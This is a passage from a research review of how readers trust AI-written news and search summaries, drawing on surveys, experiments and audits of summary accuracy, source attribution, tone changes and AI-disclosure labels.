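In August 2025 Pew Research Center also asked 5,153 American adults about search summaries. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65% saw them at least sometimes. Of those who had seen them, 20% found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not very or not at all useful. While 53% had at least some trust in the information, only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in it.

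Nearly half of the people who see these summaries don't much trust them, yet the browsing records show that people followed a summary's links on only 1% of the pages that had one. The survey and the browsing study covered different people, five months apart, and distrust need not lead to a click. A sceptic can skip the summary and choose an ordinary result, and someone who distrusts summaries in general may still accept one about the boiling point of water. Still, if people often doubted a summary enough to check it, we would expect them to follow its links more often.

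The Chrome experiment also suggests that trust is not the main factor in whether people stop at a summary. Before it began, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. Summaries reduced clicks to websites by 0.28 per search among the more comfortable people and by 0.15 among the rest. The difference was smaller when people were split by their trust in AI (0.27 against 0.19), and it was not statistically significant. Summaries had a larger effect on people over 37 than on younger people, although in Pew's survey those over 65 were half as likely as those under 30 to call the summaries very useful.

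### One-sided summaries and readers' opinions

If people read only the summary, its slant may affect what they think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each person saw an imitation results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to write only about the benefits or only about the harms, and to use nothing from outside the results.

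Afterwards, people rated their opinion of the food or practice, how likely they were to use it, and how much they supported restrictions, all on six-point scales. The table shows how far seeing a summary moved people towards its position, compared with 396 people who saw the same results without one. The effect in standard deviations is in brackets.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
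| Opinion | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| View of restrictions | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.23) |

The summaries of harms had a significant effect on all three, but the summaries of benefits significantly changed only opinions. An effect of 0.25 standard deviations is modest and would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But it came from one short text that contained no new information, on a page that also presented the other side.

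Summaries at the top changed opinions more than those in the middle. The extra effect was small, at 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, and only the effect for harms was significant on its own. Position had no significant effect on intentions or on views of restrictions. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on those who generally trusted AI more.

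Participants couldn't click on the results, so they all stopped at the search page, as most people do on Google. The experiment therefore can't show whether opening an article would have undone the effect. The researchers also asked for opinions immediately, and the shift may have faded within days. Real summaries are seldom this one-sided on purpose, but they can be by accident, like the warehouse summary that leaves out the owner's denial. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people trusted the summaries of benefits and the summaries of harms, even though each left out half of the argument on the page.

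## Errors in news summaries and what they do to trust: the BBC and Ipsos study

Someone who reads only the summary will rarely find out that it was wrong. In October 2025 the BBC published a survey it had run with the polling company Ipsos. The survey asked 2,000 people in the UK whether they trust AI to summarise accurately and whom they hold responsible when it doesn't. At the same time, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a test of how often AI assistants get the news wrong.

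### Who trusts AI to summarise accurately

According to the foreword to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report on that test, just over a third of UK adults surveyed said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. Under-35s make up a little over a quarter of UK adults, so about 30% of older adults must have said the same. Young people are more trusting, but most of the people with complete trust are probably 35 or older.

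Other surveys have found far less confidence. In Pew's American survey, only 6% of people who had seen AI search summaries trusted them a lot, and the Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. The wording probably explains much of the gap. The BBC and Ipsos asked about summaries of information, which could include a long email or the minutes of a meeting. People may also have thought they were being asked whether AI can summarise a text, which is easier to agree with than believing what it writes about a war.

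People are warier when asked about news. In September 2026 the British regulator Ofcom reported that 56% of adults trusted AI-written news less than news written by people, according to 张 (2026), in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*, a Xinhua news agency report. The same person can hold both views, because when software condenses a BBC article, a BBC reporter has already found the facts and the software only has to preserve them.

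### Blame for errors

In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of news contained errors. They were predicting their own behaviour. The figure also doesn't measure how much trust they would lose, so someone who would cancel a subscription counts the same as someone who would hesitate for a moment.

Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that 36% of people said AI companies should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even if AI summarisation caused the error. Yet 35% "instinctively" agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

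The difference between 23% and 35% is presumably due to the questions. The 23% comes from a question that also covered AI companies and regulators, while the 35% comes from a single statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. "AI-generated news" might also make people think of an article that a newspaper itself produced with AI, and it would be reasonable to blame the newspaper for that. People in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

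A reader who cannot tell where an error came from has reason to blame the publisher a little. Suppose newspapers get the death toll wrong in 1 out of 100 stories about fires, and software introduces a wrong toll into the summaries of another 9. When a summary has the wrong toll, the newspaper was at fault in one case out of ten. That justifies a slight loss of trust. The reader could reverse it by opening the article and finding the right number, but the browsing records show that few people would.

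A publisher's name sometimes appears on an error that its journalists could hardly have prevented. When Radio France asked Gemini, Google's assistant, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a video from *The Telegraph*. In January 2025, Apple suspended its summaries of the alerts that news apps send to phones, after false summaries had appeared under the BBC's name. Someone who sees such an alert has no obvious reason to blame Apple.

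People also trust AI answers more when they trust the publishers cited. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, an association of online publishers. Trust in an AI answer was over 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. AOP has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable, and the correlation may partly reflect that some people are more trusting in general. But if the pattern is roughly right, a good newspaper's name will lead more people to believe a false summary, and the newspaper may lose their trust when they discover the mistake.

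These results are about answers and summaries in general. If a cluster summary contains a false sentence, readers might blame each of the five publishers whose logos appear beside it only a little, or they might lose trust in all five over something none of them wrote. It's also unclear who would check the text. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* describes a separate survey from April and May 2025, in which 43% of UK adults said they would be more likely to trust AI use in news if someone fact-checked the output. A newspaper can fact-check summaries of its own articles, but not a summary that another company makes from several newspapers' work.

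### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

For the BBC and EBU test, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The assistants had to find sources and answer a question, which is a different task from summarising an article or cluster of articles that someone has already chosen.

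Journalists from the broadcasters rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a judgement not in the source). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

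The EBU press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the results. An answer with no source or a wrong link can count towards the 45% with significant problems even if everything in it is true. Only 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, so the other 25% of answers had significant problems of other kinds.

Gemini also raised the average. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. For the other three assistants combined, the rate works out at 34%. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers.

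The assistants did much worse on some subjects than on others. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, observed that assistants often combine information from articles published at different times, which software that summarises news clusters does by design. The assistants did badly on stories like the invented warehouse fire, with 12 dead at noon and 17 by the evening.

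The assistants also attributed statements to the wrong people. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed those words to the economy minister. Significant problems with quotations appeared in 12% of the answers that contained direct quotations, and some of the quotations seem to have been invented.

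Public broadcasters compete for readers with the companies they were judging, so they are not neutral, and the EBU used the results to press for stricter enforcement of the law. The test also had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know how a hurried journalist would have scored. Still, the ratings are based on specific faults that other people can check, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope a month after he had died.

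### What the browser audit found

The error rates are much lower in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an audit from July 2026. The researchers had Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity's browser, Comet, each summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. GPT-5.5 split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining 14.7%.

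A summary sentence that the article does not support may still be true. The researchers checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not fully support. In 38 of these, the software had only added accurate background or used something else on the page, such as the title of a video. In one, it had corrected a mistake in the article. Excluding these cases, about 14% of the sentences contained some distortion.

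The most common fault was misattribution, which affected 51 sentences, or more than one for every two summaries. Often the software merged two people's statements, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". The researchers consider most of the inaccuracies minor and rank attribution errors as less serious than inaccurate wording, but that ranking is questionable for news. For example, a summary of the warehouse fire might read, "Marta Lind and Peter Vance said that managers had locked the exits and that the city had known about the wiring." Each claim comes from an article, but the merged sentence makes the owner appear to admit what he denied.

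### Why the figures do not conflict

| | BBC and EBU test | Browser audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find sources and answer a question | Summarise one open article |
| Unit | A whole answer | A sentence |
| Judge | Journalists | GPT-5.5, with human checks |
| Date of the AI texts | May–June 2025 | February–March 2026 |
| Main result | 45% had a significant issue | 82.8% supported, 14.7% unverifiable, 2.5% contradicted |

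The browsers had the easier task because the article was already open, so they could not pick an outdated or satirical source by mistake. That ruled out most of the sourcing problems that made up much of the 45%. Summarizing a cluster is somewhere in between in difficulty, since the software starts with a set of articles but has to reconcile them.

The unit of measurement also has a large effect. Suppose that each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, and that a mistake in one sentence makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a ten-sentence summary contains at least one contradiction is then

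$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{10} \approx 0.22$$

At a contradiction rate of one sentence in 40, more than one in five ten-sentence summaries would contain a contradicted sentence if errors were independent. Ten sentences is a realistic length, because the 90 summaries that the researchers checked by hand averaged 9.8. Independence is less certain, because a browser that misinterprets an article may make several mistakes in the same summary, and then fewer summaries would contain any. The hand-checked sample had 19 contradicted sentences, so at most 19 of the 90 summaries, or 21%, contained one.

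This 22% is close to the 20% of assistants' answers that had significant accuracy problems, but partly by chance. The journalists' figure includes only significant problems, whereas many of the browsers' contradictions were small. For example, one summary stated that Trump had not attempted to reconcile with a rival, Nikki Haley, where the article mentioned "few attempts".

Serious errors become more common too when the unit is the summary. Only nine of the 880 sentences, about 1%, contained a claim with no basis in the article. But each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had a made-up claim. Changing the unit can even change which browser comes out best:

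| | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% |
| Sentences unverifiable | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Sentences contradicted | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Summaries with every sentence supported | 25.3% | 42.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. Either Comet's summaries are shorter, which leaves fewer chances for error, or its errors are concentrated in fewer summaries.

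The judges also looked for different things. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels on 94% of the sentences, a respectable rate given that two human annotators agreed on only 87% of a smaller sample. But GPT-5.5 checked only what was in the summary. A summary of the local newspaper's article that left out the owner's denial could still score 100%, while a journalist asked about context might well call the omission a significant issue. Jordaan (2026) also notes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

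Journalists may also take a single error more seriously than an accuracy percentage suggests. After a court quashed a British man's murder conviction, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened their investigation after he was exonerated. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was under way. A BBC journalist called the error "materially unfair" to the police and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. Under the audit's method, this would count as one contradicted sentence, so a ten-sentence summary with no other errors would still be 90% accurate.

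Finally, the AI texts were produced eight or more months apart, and assistants had already improved before the earlier test. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, even though the BBC had used some paid versions the first time and only free ones the second. That drop is too big to be chance, but the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The test used models like GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, yet the 45% still appears as evidence for new rules in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

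Newer AI products still vary in reliability. In the summer of 2026, the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how AI tools handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked most of the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*).

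This evidence does not support complete trust, since more than half of even Comet's summaries contained something the article did not fully support. But a reader who wants the gist of one article can reasonably rely on a browser's summary, because most sentences are faithful and outright inventions are rare. Anyone who needs to know exactly who said what should open the article. This is especially true for cluster summaries, which neither test covered, because they include more speakers for the software to confuse.

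### Changes in tone

The browser audit also measured changes that would not count as factual errors. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to rate the articles and summaries. They found that 56% of articles expressing anger received a less angry summary, while only 2% of articles without anger received an angry one. Among politically slanted articles, 31% received a less slanted summary, and 5% of neutral articles received a slanted one. These ratings are rougher than the accuracy labels. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator about 80% of the time on both anger and slant.

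The totals show how much the browsers differed:

| Share of texts with | Articles | Comet | Chrome | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some anger | 60% | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| A political slant | 39% | 37% | 32% | 25% |

All three browsers made the news much less angry. But Comet hardly reduced the total amount of slanted text, because it made some slanted articles neutral and gave a slant to nearly as many neutral ones. The audit's title therefore describes Edge and Chrome fairly but overstates what Comet did.

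The browsers also softened articles unevenly, toning down an average of 41% of those that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that criticised them. The researchers think this is at least partly because journalists often convey praise through framing, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism tends to be the substance of a critical article. That doesn't fully explain Edge, which made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it sometimes replaced "concise" with "neutral", more than three times as often for pro-Republican articles as for pro-Democratic ones.

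Fear followed a different pattern from anger. Summaries reduced it in 21% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 12% of those that didn't. One article opened with the news that firefighters had a fire under control, then described how it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they began with the outbreak and were more alarming than the article, even though every fact was right.

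Someone who reads only the summary cannot see these changes. A furious column about the locked exits at the warehouse might become a calm paragraph about safety concerns. The reader may be glad to avoid the anger, but also loses a clue that the columnist had taken a side. The audit did not test readers, so it cannot show whether softer summaries change anyone's opinions or trust. The Swiss experiment measured credibility by whether readers found a text biased, fair and objective. The calm paragraph would probably score higher on that scale than the column, even if it repeated the same unproven accusation.

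## Showing readers the sources: a US experiment and a Japanese news app

Readers could check a summary, or at least judge where it came from, if the page listed the source articles. Toff and Simon (2024), in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested how a source list and an AI disclosure each affect trust, using news stories that software had written from several outlets' reports. The stories were several hundred words long, so they were articles rather than summaries, but few other trust experiments have used text that combines a whole news cluster.

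### Three machine-written stories

The three stories came from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up that advertises a "fully autonomous" news generator. They covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), and the criminal case against Hunter Biden, whose father was then US president. The software had used five articles each for the *Barbie* and Hunter Biden stories and three for the summit story, from outlets as far apart politically as the *Washington Examiner* and the *New York Times*.

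The stories have some of the faults that come from merging articles. The one about *Barbie*, dated September 2023, calls the film "upcoming" and later describes its debut. The Hunter Biden story begins with his lawyer asking to leave the case and ends by suggesting that the lawyer, who was never a defendant, might turn "from defendant to firsthand witness". The summit story mentions "an attempted interaction" with Russia's ambassador, apparently the only part left of a reporter's anecdote.

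Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific. Each read one randomly chosen story by "Intelligent Press", a news organisation the researchers had invented. Some saw a label above the story disclosing that the organisation had used AI to generate it. The researchers adapted the label's wording from HeyWire's website. Some saw a list of the source articles below the story, with links. The researchers assigned the label and the list separately, so each story came in four versions: plain, with the label, with the list, and with both.

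Afterwards people rated three things:

- **Trust:** how trustworthy the news organisation was, from 0 to 10.
- **Accuracy:** how accurate the article was, on a four-point scale.
- **Fairness:** how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the article was fair, was unbiased, told the whole story and separated facts from opinions. The researchers averaged the four answers.

The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. HeyWire also prompted the study, but the University of Minnesota paid for it, and Toff and Simon declare no conflict of interest.

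### Less trust in the publisher, similar ratings for the article

Toff and Simon's 2023 preprint contains a regression table from which one can work out the average ratings for each version:

| | Trust | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.90 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| List only | 5.92 | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| Label only | 5.30 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Label and list | 5.63 | 2.08 | 0.40 |

(The researchers seem to have coded accuracy from 0 to 3 and fairness from −2 to 2.)

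Across stories with and without the source list, trust averaged 5.9 for unlabelled stories and 5.5 for labelled ones. The difference is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Accuracy averaged 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it, and fairness averaged 0.37 without it and 0.34 with it. Neither difference was significant.

That does not prove that the ratings were equal, but the sample was large enough to limit how big any difference is likely to be. A rough 95% confidence interval for the label's effect extends to a loss of about 0.15 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.14 for fairness. Any harm to people's opinion of the article was therefore probably smaller than the harm to their trust in the publisher. Among people who saw no source list, though, the label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.09 points, which is close to significant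 (p < 0.10).

People could report less trust while rating the story just as accurate because the trust question was about the organisation and the other questions were about the article. Someone can accept everything in an article about *Barbie* and still think less of a publisher that has no reporters on the story. "Intelligent Press" also had no existing reputation. A label might harm trust less at a newspaper that readers have known for years, or harm it more if those readers feel let down.

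The accuracy ratings also show that readers can detect little on their own. All three stories had visible faults, yet readers gave them an average accuracy rating of around 2 out of 3.

Other researchers have found a similar loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI content in social media, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in whoever disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from outlets on the opposite political side, and were just as reluctant to read it.

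One reason may be that readers assume an AI label means no human supervised the work. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) recounts that Altay and Gilardi drew this conclusion after finding that readers were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated. The assumption would be wrong for a newspaper whose editors check every summary, but roughly right for HeyWire's "fully autonomous" product.

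The experiment may understate the label's effect, because some people who saw no label may already have suspected that a machine wrote the story. Among people who left a comment, 19% of those who saw no label mentioned AI, compared with 34% of those who saw one. The name "Intelligent Press" may have given some of the unlabeled group the idea.

### Who lost trust

Before showing anyone a story, the researchers asked how much they trusted information from the news media. They had expected people with little trust in journalists to welcome a machine as more neutral. Their model estimates the label's effect as

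$$\text{effect on trust} = -0.54 - 0.18\,T$$

where *T* is the person's general trust in news. If *T* runs from −2 to 2, which fits the published averages, the estimates are:

| General trust in news | Share of participants | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust completely | 1.8% | −0.90 |
| Trust somewhat | 39.0% | −0.72 |
| Neither | 17.9% | −0.54 |
| Do not trust very much | 27.9% | −0.36 |
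| Do not trust at all | 13.4% | −0.18 |

The label lowered the publisher's rating most among people who generally trusted the news, and did not raise it among those who didn't. In the same model, distrustful people rated the publisher of unlabelled stories about 4.7 out of 10, so the difference wasn't because their ratings had little room to fall.

The pattern is less certain than the average effect. The slope of −0.18 has a standard error of 0.10, so it isn't quite significant without controls, but it is significant (−0.21, p < 0.05) when the model controls for age, politics and news habits. The model also fits a straight line, and only about 27 people trusted the news completely, so the figure of −0.90 depends mostly on everyone else's answers.

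Knowledge of journalism had a similar influence. Participants answered four quiz questions, including one on how Google News differs from CNN's website (CNN has reporters who gather information and Google doesn't). The model estimates the label's effect at +0.22 points for people who got no questions right, which is indistinguishable from zero, and at −0.65 for those who got all four right. The statistical evidence is about as strong as for general trust, and again hardly anyone was at one end of the scale, since fewer than 2% got every question wrong.

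People who know what reporters do may know better what is missing when software writes the news. Or they may just read labels more carefully, in which case the label would affect other people just as much if they noticed it. Either way, publishers have the most to lose with people who probably already read them.

### Half the loss, perhaps

In Toff and Simon's experiment, a source list offset about half of the label's effect on trust. Without a list, the label lowered trust by 0.60 points, from 5.90 to 5.30. With a list, it lowered trust by 0.29 points, from 5.92 to 5.63. Toff and Simon report that the list "largely counteracted" the effect, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

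It is uncertain whether a list of sources reduces the label's effect. The effects with and without a list differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of 0.24, a p-value of about 0.2 and a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.78. A list might remove the whole loss or might not help at all. The label's effect was significant only without a list, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ, because an effect can lose significance without changing much. The researchers would have needed about 7,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31.

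Adding a list of sources may help a publisher that has already decided to label its AI stories. Among labelled stories, those with a list scored 0.33 points higher on trust, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Their accuracy ratings were 0.12 points higher, a clearer difference relative to its margin of error. Both comparisons were picked from several after the experiment, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

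On unlabelled stories, by contrast, the list barely changed any of the ratings. Perhaps readers look for reassurance only after something has made them doubtful.

### Why a list might reassure people

A source list could raise trust because it lets readers check the story, even if they don't. Readers could also extend their trust in the listed outlets to the story itself. Or they could take the list as a sign of effort, since a writer who names five articles seems more careful than one who names none.

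Toff and Simon's experiment cannot separate these explanations. Every list named several real outlets, most of them well known, and linked to their articles, so the chance to check, the famous names and the appearance of work always came together. The researchers also don't report whether anyone opened a link. The lists had no effect on unlabelled stories, which is slight evidence against borrowed reputation, because CNN's name should have impressed those readers too. But a reader who assumes that Intelligent Press has its own reporters might take a list of other outlets as an admission of copying, which could cancel out the benefit.

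A further experiment could vary the parts separately. One version might name the outlets without linking to them, another might link to unfamiliar outlets, and a third might only state that the story drew on five articles.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with chatbot answers. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions about anything they liked and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. A citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. The researchers found the cited pages by searching Google for text that matched the finished answer, so none was actually a source for it. For 87 people, they replaced these citations with ones from other people's questions.

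People trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation worked about as well as five. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. In the rest, they never learned which website a citation referred to, so the website's reputation can't have increased their trust. If they had been counting citations as a sign of effort, five should have increased trust more than one. The remaining explanations are that people valued being able to check the sources, or perhaps just associated numbered references with careful work.

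Ding and colleagues' statistics overstate the certainty of their results a little, because they seem to have treated some 3,000 ratings as independent when each person had given ten. Their questions were also general rather than about news. But these limitations don't easily explain the result for irrelevant citations, which earned less trust than relevant ones but, the researchers report, still raised trust compared with no citations. That benefit disappeared when people checked the citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

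Readers of a news summary can usually see the outlets' names without moving the mouse, so reputation is more likely to matter. The best evidence for this is the Ipsos survey for AOP, the publishers' association. Reeves reported that trust in an AI answer in that survey rose steeply with trust in the source it cited.

Such a steep pattern implies that a list of sources can also lower readers' opinion of a story. Someone who trusts the *New York Times* may think less of a story that also lists the *Washington Examiner*, and vice versa. Zoizner and colleagues found strong preferences for like-minded outlets. The Hunter Biden list included outlets that would each put off some readers, which may be partly why the average gain from a list was small. Toff and Simon suggest varying the listed outlets in future experiments, including mixtures of partisan ones.

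### How SmartNews attributes its summaries

SmartNews, a Japanese company, runs one of the country's most popular news apps. In July 2025 it launched SmartNews AI Matome (*matome* means a round-up), which uses generative AI to cover major stories. Its output is closer to a cluster summary than HeyWire's articles are, and it attributes its text in an unusual way.

SmartNews (2025) says the software takes articles on the same topic from national newspapers, broadcasters and other partners, summarises each article separately, and puts the summaries together on one page. Every summary names its source and links to the original article. Three key points at the top of the page explain what happened, why it happened and what comes next.

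Keeping the summaries separate avoids some of the errors described earlier. For the warehouse fire, the page would have one summary with the news agency's count of 12 deaths, one with the national newspaper's count of 17 and the union official's accusation, and one with the owner's denial. Readers would see that the reports disagree and which outlet reported what. Software that summarises one article at a time is also less likely to attribute the owner's words to the police chief, though it can still confuse two people who appear in the same article.

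This arrangement also makes checking easier, because each newspaper could check the summary of its own article. SmartNews uses only articles from outlets that have given permission, so it could ask those outlets to check the summaries. But its launch announcement doesn't mention any such check or any human editing.

The three key points are more prone to error. To fill in "why it happened", the software has to choose one explanation or describe the dispute in a few words, so it could easily present the locked exits as fact. "What comes next" requires a forecast, which the articles may not contain. The announcement promises a named source for each summary but doesn't explain whether or how the key points are sourced. A hurried reader may stop after the key points and miss the part of the page with the best attribution.

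Readers also can't tell from a list of sources which outlets are missing. SmartNews began with 53 partner outlets, including the conservative newspapers *Yomiuri* and *Sankei* but not the *Asahi* or the *Mainichi*, two large left-leaning dailies. A reader who saw five names under a political story might reasonably take them for a cross-section of the Japanese press.

### What 520 readers told SmartNews

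In March 2026 SmartNews had the research company Macromill survey 520 people about AI summaries that combine several articles. Very few other surveys focus on these cluster summaries. According to SmartNews's release, *AI要約記事の閲読に関する調査を実施* (SmartNews, 2026), the respondents were news app users aged 20 to 69 who currently read such summaries in any app or service. They were not necessarily Matome users, although the news site Nippon.com's *AI-Summarized News Articles* reads as if all 520 were. Macromill matched the sample to the population by age and sex.

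Their answers were mostly favourable:

| | All (520) | Aged 20 to 39 (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Understood political and economic news better | 58.5% | 70.6% |
| Understood news of accidents, crime and society better | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Now read or spend more time on news | 46.4% | 61.8% |

Also, 63% said the summaries had interested them in subjects they had not cared about before, and 75% wanted to keep reading the summaries.

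When asked how they judge whether an AI summary is reliable, 49.8% of the 520 respondents chose clearly stated sources, 48.1% a neutral presentation and 47.3% sources that are trustworthy news organisations. These shares are too close to rank, although Nippon.com calls clear sources the most important factor. The gap between first and third place is about 13 people, and with a sample this size each percentage could be off by four points in either direction. People could evidently choose several answers, and many who want to see the sources presumably also want them to be trustworthy.

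The survey left out people who had tried AI summaries and given up, and people who had never wanted to try them. This can change the results a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people try the summaries and 400 of them come to understand the news better. If 350 of those 400 keep reading the summaries, along with 250 of the other 600, a survey of current readers would find that 350 out of 600, or 58%, understood the news better. That matches SmartNews's figure, although the summaries helped only 40% of those who tried them.

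The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells one of these products and chose what to publish. It calls the results a sign that Matome may be a "bridge" to further reading, but the survey wasn't limited to Matome.

The claim that readers "understood better" is also self-reported. Nobody tested what they knew or compared them with people who had read the original articles. Still, the SmartNews respondents didn't just approve of everything. Only 44% felt they understood entertainment and sports news better, which makes sense because a football result needs less explaining than a change in the tax law.

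The reported increase in news reading is the hardest result to interpret. The question was about the total number of articles people read or the time they spent, and someone who reads ten AI summaries a day may well include them in that total. Slightly more than half said their total had not changed, but they could have replaced articles with summaries and still given that answer.

### Wanting to see sources and opening them

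Among SmartNews's respondents, 66% said they felt reassured when a summary stated its sources. Readers can get that reassurance from the sources' names alone, so the finding doesn't show that they open the articles. SmartNews didn't report asking whether they did.

In the AOP survey, 26% of British respondents said they would click on at least one media link in ChatGPT, compared with 34% for a Google search page with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, Simon and colleagues found that a third of people who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Pew's browsing records, however, show that people clicked inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

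People may exaggerate how often they check. But part of the gap comes from counting people in one study and pages in another. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows how much this matters, because they published both figures. People checked a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had one, yet 42% of the people checked at least one citation over the course of ten questions. If everyone had been equally likely to check each answer, the share of people who checked at least once would have been

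$$1 - (1 - 0.098)^{10} \approx 0.64$$

The real figure is lower because some people checked repeatedly and most never did. A survey could therefore correctly find that four in ten people check sources, even if logs of the same people's behaviour show checks on only one answer in ten.

"Checking" here meant only moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded both that and actual clicks for several chatbots. People checked references most with ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Those rates are well above Google's 1%, presumably in part because people pay more attention in an experiment than when looking something up at home. Satisfaction with the answers was high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

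Trust in the named outlet doesn't reliably lead to a click either. In the AOP survey, about a third of people felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely distrusted it. Reeves explains the first result by saying that people who see a trusted name are satisfied with the answer they already have. The second makes sense because there is little point in checking a claim against a newspaper one doesn't believe. Publishers dislike losing these visits, and readers can end up relying on a familiar name instead of using the link to check the summary.

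Younger people were the most enthusiastic about AI summaries in Japan, but the age pattern in Britain was less consistent. A fifth of Britons in their late twenties and early thirties said they would definitely need to click on a news link, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those aged 55 or over. How often people use AI Mode may matter more than their age. Around a quarter of people who used it about once a month ended their search there, compared with nearly 40% of daily users. Reeves takes this as evidence that frequent use makes people stop there more often, though people who are content with a quick answer would also be more likely to use AI Mode every day.

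SmartNews could find out whether readers of cluster summaries behave the same way. Each Matome summary has its own link, so the company could publish how often people tap these links and whether they tap more when the outlets disagree.

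## Telling readers how the text was made: a Dutch laboratory study of short and detailed notices

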